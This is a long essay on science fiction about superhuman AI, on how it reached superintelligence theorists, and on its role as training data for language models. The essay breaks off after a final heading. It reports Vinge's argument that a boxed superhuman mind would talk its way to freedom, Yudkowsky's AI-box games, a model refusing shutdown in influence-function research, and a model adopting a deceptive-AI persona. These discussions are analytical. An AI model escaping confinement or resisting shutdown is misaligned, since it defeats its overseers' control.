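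The Overmind's existence may be good enough to justify the deception and the loss, but no character in the novel can find out whether it is. Frederik Pohl and C. M. Kornbluth turned this doubt into a plot in *Wolfbane* (1959), in which people who empty their minds by meditating sometimes vanish. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Transcendence* entry, aliens are harvesting them as components for a machine. To the friends they leave behind, this would look like ascending to a higher state. When people can't check what such a change leads to, it should matter more whether they were told the truth and allowed to refuse.

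### Religion in scientific dress

Samuelson mainly complains that Clarke turned a scientific speculation into a supernatural fable. The Overmind resembles God, the children's change resembles Nirvana or becoming "as little children" to enter heaven, and the Overlords resemble fallen angels. Clarke explains telepathy by the Overmind, and explains the Overmind through the Overlords, who don't understand it. Samuelson calls the result closer to wish-fulfilment than to disinterested speculation. Huntington likes the novel far more, but his reading partly supports this criticism. He says humans in Clarke's work reach the higher state "by grace, not by man's own works", which is a Christian doctrine of salvation with the aliens in God's place.

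Samuelson found Clarke's story too religious for science fiction, but Christianity Today's *Refiner's Fire* (1978) objects to the kind of religion in it. The article connects Clarke's superminds with Manichaeanism, the belief that the body is evil in itself, and with a faith that evolution will purge us of it.

Clarke seems to have had doubts as well, since the paperback carried a note that the opinions in the book were not the author's. Samuelson suspects Clarke knew that its mystical side might not suit a scientifically minded audience. *Immortal Man and Mortal Overlord* points instead to the Overlords' verdict that "The stars are not for Man". Clarke hoped for the opposite in everything else he wrote, and feared that this novel would seem to repudiate the rest.

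Stapledon answered a similar charge in advance. In the preface to *Star Maker*, he says he deliberately used the words "spiritual" and "worship" to describe an attempt to see human concerns as part of a much larger whole while still caring about them. He adds that the experience is "a mere sham and a snare" unless it makes people more determined to serve humanity. His book is also hard to dismiss as wish-fulfilment, because its god doesn't love anyone and its greatest mind dies in the cold.

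Huntington defends Clarke's myth of progress by arguing that it belongs to the world of the novel and that readers accept it when they suspend disbelief. This argument supports the novel as a work of art, but a reader who finishes the book believing that humanity really is heading toward something like the Overmind would need separate evidence for that belief.

The resemblance to religion may also have a more practical cause. The encyclopedia quotes the novelist Alfred Bester as saying that a story can build to a climax so high that the only way to finish it is to "go mystic". Campbell had told Vinge that nobody could write a superhuman mind, and a writer who reaches that limit still needs an ending. Religion has thousands of years of language for beings beyond human understanding, so writers borrow it. Borrowing that language doesn't show whether the hope is true or false, and neither does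 the later charge that belief in the Singularity is a faith.

A writer who describes a greater mind in religious language risks assuming that it is good without arguing for it, because believers usually take God's goodness for granted. Brown's computer also calls itself God, and the man by the switch knows at once that he can't infer from the title how it will treat him.

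## How the stories reached the theorists of superintelligence

Science fiction writers had many of these ideas before the theorists of superintelligence did, but that doesn't show where the theorists got them. The best evidence of influence is a theorist's own statement that names a story or credits fiction with an idea. Documented contact is weaker evidence. It means a theorist read an author's work, knew him or worked with him, but left no record of taking anything from him. The weakest evidence, and the easiest to find, is a resemblance between a story and a theory.

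A resemblance between a story and a theory is weak evidence that the story influenced the theorist, because anyone who noticed that machines were improving and people weren't could wonder what would happen when the machines got ahead. A theorist's own statement that a story influenced them isn't conclusive either. People often reach an idea some other way and then cite a famous book because their audience will know it.

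### Turing and *Erewhon*

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, gave two talks on thinking machines in 1951. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes his warning that machines might think better than we do, and that we would "feel greatly humbled" even if we kept them in check by turning off the power at strategic moments. Turing added that pigs or rats could in theory overtake us too, but that machines were much closer to doing so. He thought that if machines overtook us at all, it would almost certainly be within a thousand years.

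In the other talk, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he said that machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", since they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that we should expect them to take control eventually, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*". Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* includes this line.

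Turing names Butler's novel *Erewhon*, which is direct evidence that the story reached him, but it is less clear what he took from it. Butler's machines gain control because people come to depend on them, and they never out-think anybody. Turing seems to have borrowed this outcome but given it a different cause, the machines' superior thinking.

Turing may also have borrowed some of Butler's humour. He predicted that intellectuals would oppose intelligent machines for fear of losing their jobs, but thought they were probably wrong to worry, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Butler said he had meant the machine takeover as a joke. Eighty years later Turing, who was building computers, cited it as something to expect, perhaps jokingly. Scholars disagree about how seriously he meant all this.

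### Good's unnamed story

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during and after the war, complained that hardly anyone outside science fiction discussed machines that design better machines. In doing so, he acknowledged that writers had discussed them before him. He also mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one, but identified it only as "one science fiction story".

Good is acknowledging there that the idea had appeared earlier in fiction, but he doesn't say he learned it that way. He had been writing about it for years. In a 1959 report he predicted that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that this would set off an "explosion" that might lead to Utopia or the extermination of the human race. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good raises the problem of the reluctant machine without mentioning any story. He writes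 that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself, but that people could get round this by letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He may have had the story in mind and left it out, or he may have thought of the problem himself and come across the story later.

Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932) has machines designing better machines, but it is not the story in question, because its machine F-1 builds its successor without complaint, even though the work ruins it. Good may have read Campbell's story as well, but the only evidence is the resemblance between their ideas.

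Another resemblance shows how misleading this sort of evidence can be. In the 1962 essay, Good supposes that America and Russia build the first two intelligent machines, which meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and decide to join into one. He cheerfully calls this a possible route to world government. Four years later D. F. Jones published *Colossus*, in which an American and a Soviet computer also link up. If the novel had come first, it would look like an obvious source for Good. Jones might have read Good, but the Cold War could have suggested the same two countries to both of them.

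### The advisers to *2001*

Good and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, both advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*. This is a link between science fiction and the theory of superintelligence, but the advice went from the theorists to the film. Archivists at Virginia Tech, where Good later taught, write that HAL "presumably owed much" to him. The extent of his influence is uncertain because his work as a consultant doesn't show which of his ideas Kubrick used.

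Minsky left a fuller account in Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*. He recalls that Kubrick first came to find out about computer graphics, then decided that animators could draw the screens better by hand. Kubrick invited him to the studio and told him little about the plot, but asked whether computers would be able to speak coherently by 2001. Minsky replied that their voices would be very good but that he doubted they would understand much of what they were saying. HAL understands everything, so Kubrick and Clarke evidently did not follow his prediction. The contribution Minsky could point to was the design of the hands on the ship's pod. In *I created part of "2001: A Space Odyssey"*, Minsky (2011) says that he sketched them, probably on the back of an envelope, and that Kubrick built them exactly as drawn. Clarke's novel mentions both advisers, as the Chessprogramming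 wiki notes.

Fiction was more likely to have reached Minsky, who says in Web of Stories' *Why I prefer science fiction to general literature* that he had read very little except science fiction and science, because ordinary novels all seemed the same to him. He knew Asimov, Heinlein and Vinge and called such people "my community", and Clarke lived for a time on the third floor of his house. In *Olaf Stapledon's science fiction*, Minsky (2011) suggests that Stapledon may have been among the first to imagine humans evolving into a more intelligent form. In a 1966 article, Minsky predicted that programs able to improve themselves would begin a rapid evolutionary process. His reading probably had something to do with this prediction, but he doesn't trace it to any story in these recollections, so only his contact with science fiction is documented.

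### Von Neumann's singularity

Fiction plays no visible part in the early history of the word "singularity". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/*x* does at *x* = 0. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in a 1958 tribute to his friend John von Neumann, a computing pioneer who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about how accelerating technological progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

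People today often quote the sentence as von Neumann's own. In *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, Smith corrects one article that dated it to 1958, when von Neumann was already dead, and points out that Ulam was paraphrasing. Ulam described the draft as "written in haste" and still uncorrected in his covering letter to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, which is in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Ulam Obituary* (1957) file. So the exact words may be as much Ulam's as von Neumann's.

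Neither man seems to have meant superhuman minds. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quotes the passage and comments that von Neumann still appears to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge gave "singularity" its present meaning, and fiction certainly influenced him.

### Vinge's route from fiction to theory

Vernor Vinge wrote stories about superhuman minds and produced a theory of them that other researchers took up. Stanisław Lem also wrote such stories, and he attempted a theory in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a non-fiction book about machine intelligence and other subjects. But according to *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, the book had no complete English translation until 2014, and most of the theory in this section already existed by then.

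Vinge encountered the problem while writing fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee linked to a computer. He couldn't write the sequel, about a human being, and Campbell told him that nobody could. In notes he later published with the story, Vinge wrote that he had tried a straightforward extrapolation of technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss".

In "True Names" (1981), Vinge came a little closer to portraying a superhuman mind. Mr. Slippery expands his mind to fight the Mailman, a stranger who communicates only through slow, written messages. The Mailman turns out to be a forgotten government security program that has grown by itself, and it is slow because it takes a long time to imitate a person. Vinge can write both minds because the program is slow and Mr. Slippery becomes an ordinary man again at the end. Minsky wrote an afterword to a later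 edition.

Vinge's detective novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) is set after nearly everyone has vanished. The survivors argue over rival explanations, including an alien attack. The detective solves a murder but never finds proof of what happened to humanity.

Between these two works, Vinge had started to make the case in nonfiction. In a January 1983 column for *Omni* magazine, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and he compared what would follow to the centre of a black hole. He was already planning his story about the computer-linked man before Good's famous paper appeared, so he can hardly have got the problem from Good, although some commentators credit Good with the idea. Singularity Weblog, for instance, says that Good greatly influenced Vinge. Vinge does quote Good at length in 1993, and Good probably helped him to state the argument.

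### The 1993 essay

Vinge wrote the essay for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He defines the Singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", brought about by the creation of minds with greater than human intelligence. Such minds would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds. Vinge compares the change to the rise of humanity. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, whereas people can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster, and a superhuman mind would outpace us in the same way.

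Vinge's Singularity is broader than Good's intelligence explosion because the superhuman mind needn't be a machine. He gives four routes to such a mind, and all four have counterparts among the stories in his list of sources, though he doesn't pair them himself.

| Route | A story that Vinge cites |
|---|---|
| Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent | His own "True Names", for a machine mind that runs slowly |
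| A large network and its users wake up as one mind | Michael Swanwick's *Vacuum Flowers*, for how nightmarish this could be |
| People and computers become so closely linked that the user counts as superhuman | "Bookworm, Run!" and Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" |
| Biologists improve the human intellect | Greg Bear's "Blood Music", in which a researcher makes his own cells intelligent |

The first three routes depend on computer hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades. From this trend Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Enthusiasts had already been promising that for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He also explained how he might be wrong. Most participants at a 1992 workshop thought that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a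 minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people supposed. If so, the machines of the day might be ten billion times too weak, and hardware progress would level off before any machine reached greater-than-human intelligence.

Vinge then considers and rejects two ways of keeping such a mind safe. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed confining it and examining its results. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given some years, he says, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Ten years for the prisoner would be just over five minutes for the masters. They could protect themselves by taking a week to consider each piece of advice, but that would give the prisoner about nineteen thousand years to prepare the next one. The argument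 is strongest if the masters want the advice badly enough to use it quickly, which they presumably do, since they built the prisoner.

The prisoner Vinge imagines only thinks faster than its captors, which he calls "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be a different kind of mind. He doubts that speed alone could produce it, since a sped-up dog's mind might think for the equivalent of a thousand years without reaching any human insight.

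The other safeguard is to build in rules like Asimov's. Vinge thinks rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than one without them, so people competing with each other would choose the dangerous kind. He expects a legal ban like the one he cites from Frank Herbert's *Dune* to fail too, because it would only ensure that somebody else got the machines first. His argument assumes, without much discussion, that rivals can't agree on a ban or check that the others are keeping it, and that customers won't pay more for a machine they can trust.

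Vinge suggests that science fiction writers perhaps "felt the first concrete impact", because they write specific stories about what technology may do. Stapledon could put his greatest minds millions of years in the future, but later writers found that their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall" only a short way into the future. Even travel between the planets now seemed to belong to a time after humanity.

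The writers' inability to portray this future is weaker evidence about it than it sounds. They may have failed because novels need characters whom readers can follow. Vinge himself can describe a little of it. Near the end of the essay, he predicts that superhuman minds will copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate far faster than speech allows. His evidence that other people were also coming to recognise the danger is thin too. He cites four works from the 1960s to the 1980s, of which three are fiction and two are his own.

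Fiction clearly influenced Vinge's essay. Nine of its thirty listed sources are stories or novels, and Vinge says what he used them for. For example, he cites a Larry Niven story for its chilling picture of an immortal mind that stops growing and ends up like a tape loop. Oddly, when he quotes Good's argument, he leaves out the two sentences in which Good recommends taking science fiction seriously.

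### Extropians, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

The idea spread next among the Extropians, technological optimists who hoped to overcome ageing and the limits of the human mind. Max More and Tom Morrow had started their magazine, *Extropy*, in California in 1988, and much of the group's discussion took place by email. In the late 1990s the economist Robin Hanson gathered a debate on Vinge's Singularity, joined by More, the novelists David Brin and Damien Broderick, and the young philosopher Nick Bostrom. By then the participants treated Vinge's wall as a claim that might be false. One contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* argued that even if we were like ants to superhuman minds, we could still expect to draw some simple conclusions about how they would behave, since other creatures survive among people, often at our expense, with only a very limited understanding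 of us.

Eliezer Yudkowsky took part in the same circles as a teenager and co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to work on artificial intelligence. He has said that he turned to the subject at sixteen because of Vinge's passage about the abyss, which he found in the notes to a collection of Vinge's stories. This is the clearest link in this history between a story and a theorist, since Vinge said that the story led him to the problem and Yudkowsky said that he read Vinge's comment on it.

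Yudkowsky later became suspicious of fiction, and in a 2007 essay he objected to people who treat *The Matrix* or *The Terminator* as evidence in discussions of real AI. But he kept using stories to explain things. In "That Alien Message" (2008), the human race discovers that it is living in a simulation run by much slower beings, and patiently works its way out. The story puts humanity in the position of Vinge's prisoner. Yudkowsky had also turned this situation into an experiment of sorts in 2002, when he played a captive AI in typed conversations with volunteers who acted as its guards. The first two let him out. He never published the transcripts, so nobody can judge whether his arguments would have worked on anyone else.

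Bostrom has long been wary of fiction. In a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, he described a "good-story bias", in which people find a future more plausible because it would make a good film. Sudden extinction with no warning would make a poor film. In *Superintelligence*, he avoids the word "singularity" because he finds it too confused to be useful. He also writes that Good "might have been the first" to set out the essentials of an intelligence explosion (the passage is reproduced on Bookmate). That may be fair if he means a general argument, but Good himself had said that the point was familiar in science fiction.

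### From superhuman people to machines

The superhuman person disappeared from the theory only gradually. In his 1962 essay, Good wrote that if machine intelligence reached a ceiling, the main hope of rapid progress would lie with "specially bred men and women", who might then find a way past it. Much of Vinge's 1993 essay is about what he called intelligence amplification, the use of computers to make people cleverer. He recommended letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and treating the internet as a tool for thinking together.

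Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be a safer route. A friend who read a draft pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", which is roughly the plot of *Odd John*. Vinge conceded that a mind built from nothing might be kinder than one descended from animals that had fought to survive.

Bostrom still lists better human brains among the paths to superintelligence, but most of his book concerns machines. One reason is speed, since a human generation takes twenty years or more and a programmer can copy software in minutes. Another is that the planned breeding that interested Good had acquired a terrible history.

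The change from plots to arguments mattered at least as much. A fiction writer has to decide what a superhuman mind wants, so Radius wants to be a master and Odd John wants an island. Bostrom can leave the goal unspecified and ask what a machine would do with almost any goal, and a critic can then dispute a single step of his argument. He still opens *Superintelligence* with a fable, in which some sparrows decide to find an owl's egg and raise an owl to help them build their nests. One sparrow asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl, but the others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough and fly off to look for one.

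## Whether fiction tells us anything about real machines

Some theorists of superintelligence took ideas from stories, but that doesn't show that the stories are any guide to real machines. Most people who argue about this rely on a few films and novels they remember well. A few researchers have instead studied a large number of works.

### Counting the stories

For *The Cybernetic Imagination in Science Fiction* (1980), the American academic Patricia Warrick collected 225 works about computers and robots, mostly short stories, published between 1930 and 1977. She chose thirty-three features to record, including the date, the setting, the computer's job and whether the plot developed through conflict, puzzle-solving or something else. She then used a computer to analyse the results, but she never listed all thirty-three features, which makes the analysis hard to repeat.

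Warrick also sorted the fictional worlds into three types. An isolated system has one or two characters and a single problem, a closed system is a static society, usually a grim one, and an open system changes as people explore and learn. She thought open systems made the best science fiction because people and machines could get along in them. According to the publisher's summary, which the blog post *cybernetic science fiction* reproduces, she condemned the "pessimism and poor science" of much writing after the Second World War. Her complaint about pessimism partly follows from her method, because any period that produced many grim societies will look bad if those societies count as the inferior type.

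The *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* entry on Patricia S. Warrick calls her study impressively thorough but says it concentrates on Asimov. Fryers and Harmes's *Cybernetic Imaginations* (2026) calls it a landmark and adds that few larger studies of the subject have appeared since.

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope to live much longer but fear losing their identity, and they hope to stop working but fear becoming redundant. They hope machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will then stop needing one another. They also hope for power over others but fear the machines will turn on them. Control links each hope to its fear. Colossus, for example, gives its makers military power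 until they can no longer switch it off.

The largest collection is the least reliable as a record of fiction. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) used a language model to list 824 works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, including films, television series, novels and 95 scientific books. The model then generated from memory the important decisions in each work, and added better and worse alternatives, which produced 9,056 questions. People judged the possible answers to 51 of these questions. They approved of the fictional machines' decisions only 21.2% of the time. They approved of the answers a language model chose 79.4% of the time, or 95.8% when the model also had a set of rules derived from the stories.

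The researchers never checked the model's accounts against the works themselves, and they admit that it got some things wrong. In its version of *The Terminator*, the defence computer Skynet launches a nuclear strike to preserve life on the planet, whereas in the film it sees people as a threat to itself. The researchers argue that such errors hardly matter, because an invented dilemma can still test a machine's values. That is fair, but the errors mean that the 21.2% can't be taken as a fact about science fiction. The model also looked only for moments of decision, so it would leave out most of the voyage in which HAL runs his ship properly.

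The comparison with real AI is even weaker, because choosing a decent answer from a list is much easier than behaving decently. A questionnaire doesn't test the kind of behaviour seen in 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

### What the British public had heard

If stories shape what people expect of AI, surveys might show it. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reported an online survey of 1,078 people in Britain, weighted to represent the population. Those who had heard of AI saw eight claims, one for each of the four hopes and four fears. They rated each claim twice on a scale of 1 to 10, first from concerned to excited, then from unlikely to likely. The percentages below count only scores of 1 to 3 and 8 to 10.

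| What AI might do | Had heard this | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Make us over-reliant and replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Strengthen our military power | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |
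| Let us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Make us prefer AI to people | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |

Only the prospects of an easier life and a longer one excited more people than they worried. The perfect friend worried nearly three times as many people as it excited, although the researchers had meant it as a hope. The researchers suggest that people could see the fear that matched this hope.

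The researchers call the claim about powerful computers "Uprising", but its wording mentions no rebellion. A person could think it likely that computers will become more powerful than us and still expect them to do as they are told. So the 30% who thought it likely weren't necessarily expecting anything like *R.U.R.*

In a 1982 review of Warrick's book, James Tomayko said that the public gets its impressions of AI through science fiction. Cave and colleagues didn't ask people in their survey what they read or watched. When they asked people to describe AI to a friend, only 14 of the 622 who answered mentioned fiction, which they rightly say is too few to support a conclusion. Every work named was a film or television series. People may also pick up an idea without remembering where it came from, and a quarter of the answers mentioned robots, which are far more common in films than in most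 people's lives.

In Britain, fear of AI seems to have grown as people have got used to it, whereas one might expect it to fade if films were its main cause. The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* reports that a third of the public now use chatbots at least monthly, and that people have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on society as their experience of it has increased. In May, Euronews (2026) reported another British survey that found more fear than excitement. Its co-author Bobby Duffy singled out the effect on jobs, particularly at entry level. Fiction may still have an influence, but graduates who can't find a first job have reason enough to worry whether or not they have seen films about robots.

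### What the samples leave out

Most of this work covers stories in English. Cave and Dihal drew the hopes and fears they discuss from English-language Western works, and the survey report warns against applying its results to the rest of the world, noting that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about having an AI as a friend. According to Reviews in History, the essay collection *AI Narratives* is also limited to the English-speaking West. Taylor and Dorin, who surveyed early writing about machines that reproduce and evolve, admit that they searched mainly in English and may have missed relevant work. A later collection, *Imagining AI*, begins to fill the gap with chapters on French stories about AI, German science fiction and the Italian comic *Ranxerox*.

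The omission could matter a good deal. Karel Čapek wrote in Czech and Stanisław Lem in Polish, and English readers know them through translation. Nobody can tell from an English sample how many writers like them were never translated, or whether the machines in their fiction behaved differently.

The samples also favor famous stories. A language model asked to list stories about robots will presumably name the ones people have written about most. Those tend to be memorable, and a robot that murders the crew is easier to remember than one that works properly. This bias may be weaker in Warrick's magazine stories, but an editor had already chosen each of them from the submissions.

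### Does it matter where a belief came from?

Several critics think that the worry about superintelligence comes from fiction, religion or the habits of the people who hold it. Ted Chiang argued in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News that technology entrepreneurs who imagined an AI destroying civilisation to grow more strawberries were describing their own companies. He pointed out that start-ups also try to win markets by pursuing one goal regardless of the consequences. A piece in boundary 2 online similarly attributes a "new Frankensteinism" to the "digital overlords of Silicon Valley".

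Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued in 2024 that the drive to build AI with general abilities grew out of movements they trace to eugenics, including Extropianism. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker treats Silicon Valley's hopes for AI and space settlement as science fiction mistaken for a plan, and likens their promise of escape from death to religion.

The usual reply is that a belief's origin doesn't make it false. Someone who first heard of rabies from a horror film should still avoid rabid dogs. Eden complains that critics of the Singularity often attack the plots of films, and that some have even attributed those plots to writers who explicitly rejected them. He prefers objections to the theory itself, such as the physicist Eric Chaisson's. Chaisson accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may come, but sees no reason to think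 it would matter more than earlier steps in the evolution of complex systems.

The reply works well against the charge about origins. Anyone can examine the steps in I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion without knowing what Good read. But the reply is less convincing when a belief depends on someone's judgement. Suppose ten experts each put the chance of catastrophe at one in five and can't say how they got the figure. A reader has to decide how far to trust them, and if all ten grew up on the same novels, their agreement would count for less than ten separate opinions. Critics can fairly ask where such a figure came from, although they won't learn from the answer whether it should be higher or lower.

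The critics also have arguments that don't depend on historical links to eugenics. Gebru and Torres say that engineers can't properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can specify what it should do in every situation. This is a reasonable point, and it is compatible with the fear of superintelligence, since both are reasons not to build such a system.

In a 2021 essay for *The New Yorker*, Chiang challenged the idea of an intelligence explosion by comparing a self-improving machine to a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a machine can run. A good compiler can produce a faster version of itself, but repeating the process soon brings no further gain. The example shows that a program can improve itself without setting off an explosion. But a compiler only applies improvements that people have already thought of, whereas Good's machine would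 find new ones. Despite their weaknesses, the AI companies' own reports from 2026 are better evidence about such a machine than compilers are.

Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, thinks people overestimate the danger of an armed, independent AI wiping out humanity and underestimate the harm from deepfakes and the loss of privacy. She notes that dystopian stories are everywhere. Those stories may help explain why the fear is common, but whether people overestimate the danger depends on how large the danger is.

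### Choosing what happens

Yudkowsky fears superintelligence, but in a 2007 essay he made one of the best-known arguments against using fiction to support such fears. He wrote that more than half the people he introduced to the subject of advanced AI immediately brought up a film or Asimov's robots. Some of them defended this as a harmless way to start, since nobody claimed the stories were true. According to the summary reposted in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence* (MinibearRex, 2011), the mistake is drawing conclusions about the world from things that somebody made up and selected to write fiction.

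A story can distort people's expectations of real machines even if they don't believe it. Psychologists have found that an arbitrary number can pull people's estimates towards it even when they know it is arbitrary. Yudkowsky thinks a film can do the same, because people start from the robot war they have seen and adjust it a little, when they might have done better to start somewhere else.

Suppose a magazine editor fills every issue with six stories that end in disaster, three in narrow escape and one in triumph, because that mixture sells. He will print the same mixture whether the real chance of disaster is one in a thousand or one in two, so a reader can't learn anything about that chance by counting the stories, even with 800 more issues to count.

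Fryers and Harmes report that in 2023 James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*, said of the film's warning about AI, "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen". He may well be right that AI weapons are dangerous, but the film isn't evidence of it, because Skynet attacks only because he and his co-writer decided it would.

Comforting stories are no better evidence about real machines than frightening ones. A person who expects to be able to switch off a dangerous machine because Bowman disconnects HAL is relying on fiction, and so is someone who trusts future machines because Asimov's turn out to be kind. Someone who dismisses a warning about AI because it reminds them of Skynet and the film is silly makes the same mistake, since the film's silliness has no bearing on whether the warning is right.

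People disagree even about what happens in the *Terminator* films. Eden uses Skynet as his example of the malevolent machine that serious writers reject. But in *Terminator 2*, a character explains that Skynet fought back when people tried to switch it off, which is much closer to the argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on.

Some readers think this is too hard on fiction. *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008) quotes one, Jim Fehlinger, who complained that "hard-core futurists" had begun to dismiss all science fiction as an irrational way to think about the future. Others have defended novels as a way to explore situations too complicated for analysis, where any summary would lose what matters. They have a point, because a writer who spends a year working out how a town would live with a new machine may notice consequences that a two-page argument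 would miss. But those consequences still need checking, because the writer could have chosen different ones. Yudkowsky's fictional dialogues have faced the same criticism, since the author of a dialogue also decides which character is right.

### What a story can legitimately do

A story can show that something is possible, in the limited sense that its parts fit together. Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" is a good answer to the claim that only a hateful machine could do serious harm, because Joe is friendly and tells people how to commit murder. A single fictional example can refute a claim that something could never happen, but only if every step in it could really happen. Hamilton's story about Pollard, who evolves in an evening, reads smoothly even though nobody could do that. The philosopher Huw Price has said that the imagination used in fiction is likely to be extremely important for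 understanding the range of possible futures. Fiction can help us see that range, but we need other sources to estimate how likely each future is.

Stories can also reveal unstated assumptions. One of the questions in *SciFi-Benchmark* comes from the film *WALL-E*, in which a robot that has spent centuries compacting rubbish on a deserted Earth finds a green shoot growing in an old boot. Its orders don't cover plants, because whoever wrote them assumed that everything on the ground would be rubbish. The human judges agreed that the robot should save the plant. An engineer can learn from this to check what else an order assumes, even without believing that Earth will ever look like that.

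Fiction is perhaps most useful for testing rules, as Asimov did with his Three Laws. Sermanet and colleagues do something similar on a much larger scale. They used a language model to derive a rule from *R.U.R.* that forbids a robot to start violence against people except in immediate self-defence. But HAL could claim self-defence when Bowman comes to disconnect him, and Colossus could say much the same about anyone who tampers with its missiles. These cases show that the rule needs another clause, even if we don't know how often they would arise.

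The researchers expected this kind of trouble because science fiction is so often about conflict, so they had the model check its own rules. While assembling one list of 128 rules, it rejected 1,446 candidates because they overlapped with others and 579 because they had ethical problems. The finished lists did well on a separate test built from real photographs and hospital reports of injuries, where they were among the best that the researchers tried. The model's faulty memory of invented events was an unreliable source of rules, but this test didn't come from fiction. Even so, the researchers warn that nobody should use the rules where safety has to be guaranteed.

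## Stories about AI as training data for AI

A story about AI can affect how real machines behave if engineers use it to build them, even if it is worthless as evidence about those machines. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text, much of it fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites Alex Reisner's finding in *The Atlantic* that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. Some of those books presumably include stories about computers that resist being turned off.

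### Playing the part of an AI

In pretraining, a model learns to predict how a text continues. To predict stories well, it has to learn how different kinds of character behave, for example that a detective asks questions and a rejected lover makes a scene. In post-training, developers reward the model for behaving like a helpful assistant. When someone then tells the model that it is an AI, it relies on post-training in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones it may behave like the AIs in its pretraining text, many of which lie, scheme and fight to stay switched on.

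*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) pointed out that the rogue AI that attacks people to protect itself is a familiar science fiction trope, and that a chatbot will start to play this role if given a suitable prompt. In March 2025, Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out the wider worry, under the name "self-fulfilling misalignment", that text predicting bad behavior by AI could teach models to behave that way. A research paper predicting that powerful AI will deceive people could have this effect just as a novel could. Turner thinks the mechanism is probably real, but in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* he calls the problem still "pretty hypothetical".

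A model can start to behave the way its training data describes an AI behaving. Transformer recounts an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that a company named Latent AI makes a chatbot named Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model in a prompt that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Something similar happened by accident at Anthropic, though the source was research rather than science fiction. An early version of Claude 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from research transcripts that Anthropic had published, probably because the transcripts had ended up in its training data. Anthropic had to take extra steps to stop it.

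### Tracing an answer to a novel

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, tried to find the training texts behind particular answers. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if a given passage were added to its training text. In one answer, an early Anthropic assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 52 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), the most influential passage came from *2010*, Arthur C. Clarke's 1982 sequel to *2001*. In it, HAL tells the departing crew that he is sorry they can't stay. The second most influential passage was about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Most of the other influential passages were science fiction about lifelike AIs.

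The assistant had also produced a plan for making endless paperclips and a speech about acquiring power. The influential texts for both were almost all articles about the dangers of AI. One included the argument that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

This is suggestive, but nobody removed the Clarke passage and retrained the model to see whether its answer changed. The method only approximates the effect of small changes to a trained model. The researchers applied it to the model before post-training and could search only a fraction of the training text. The passage about the man in the desert also gives reason to doubt that removing HAL would achieve much, because people and animals try to stay alive throughout human writing.

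### Four versions of one model

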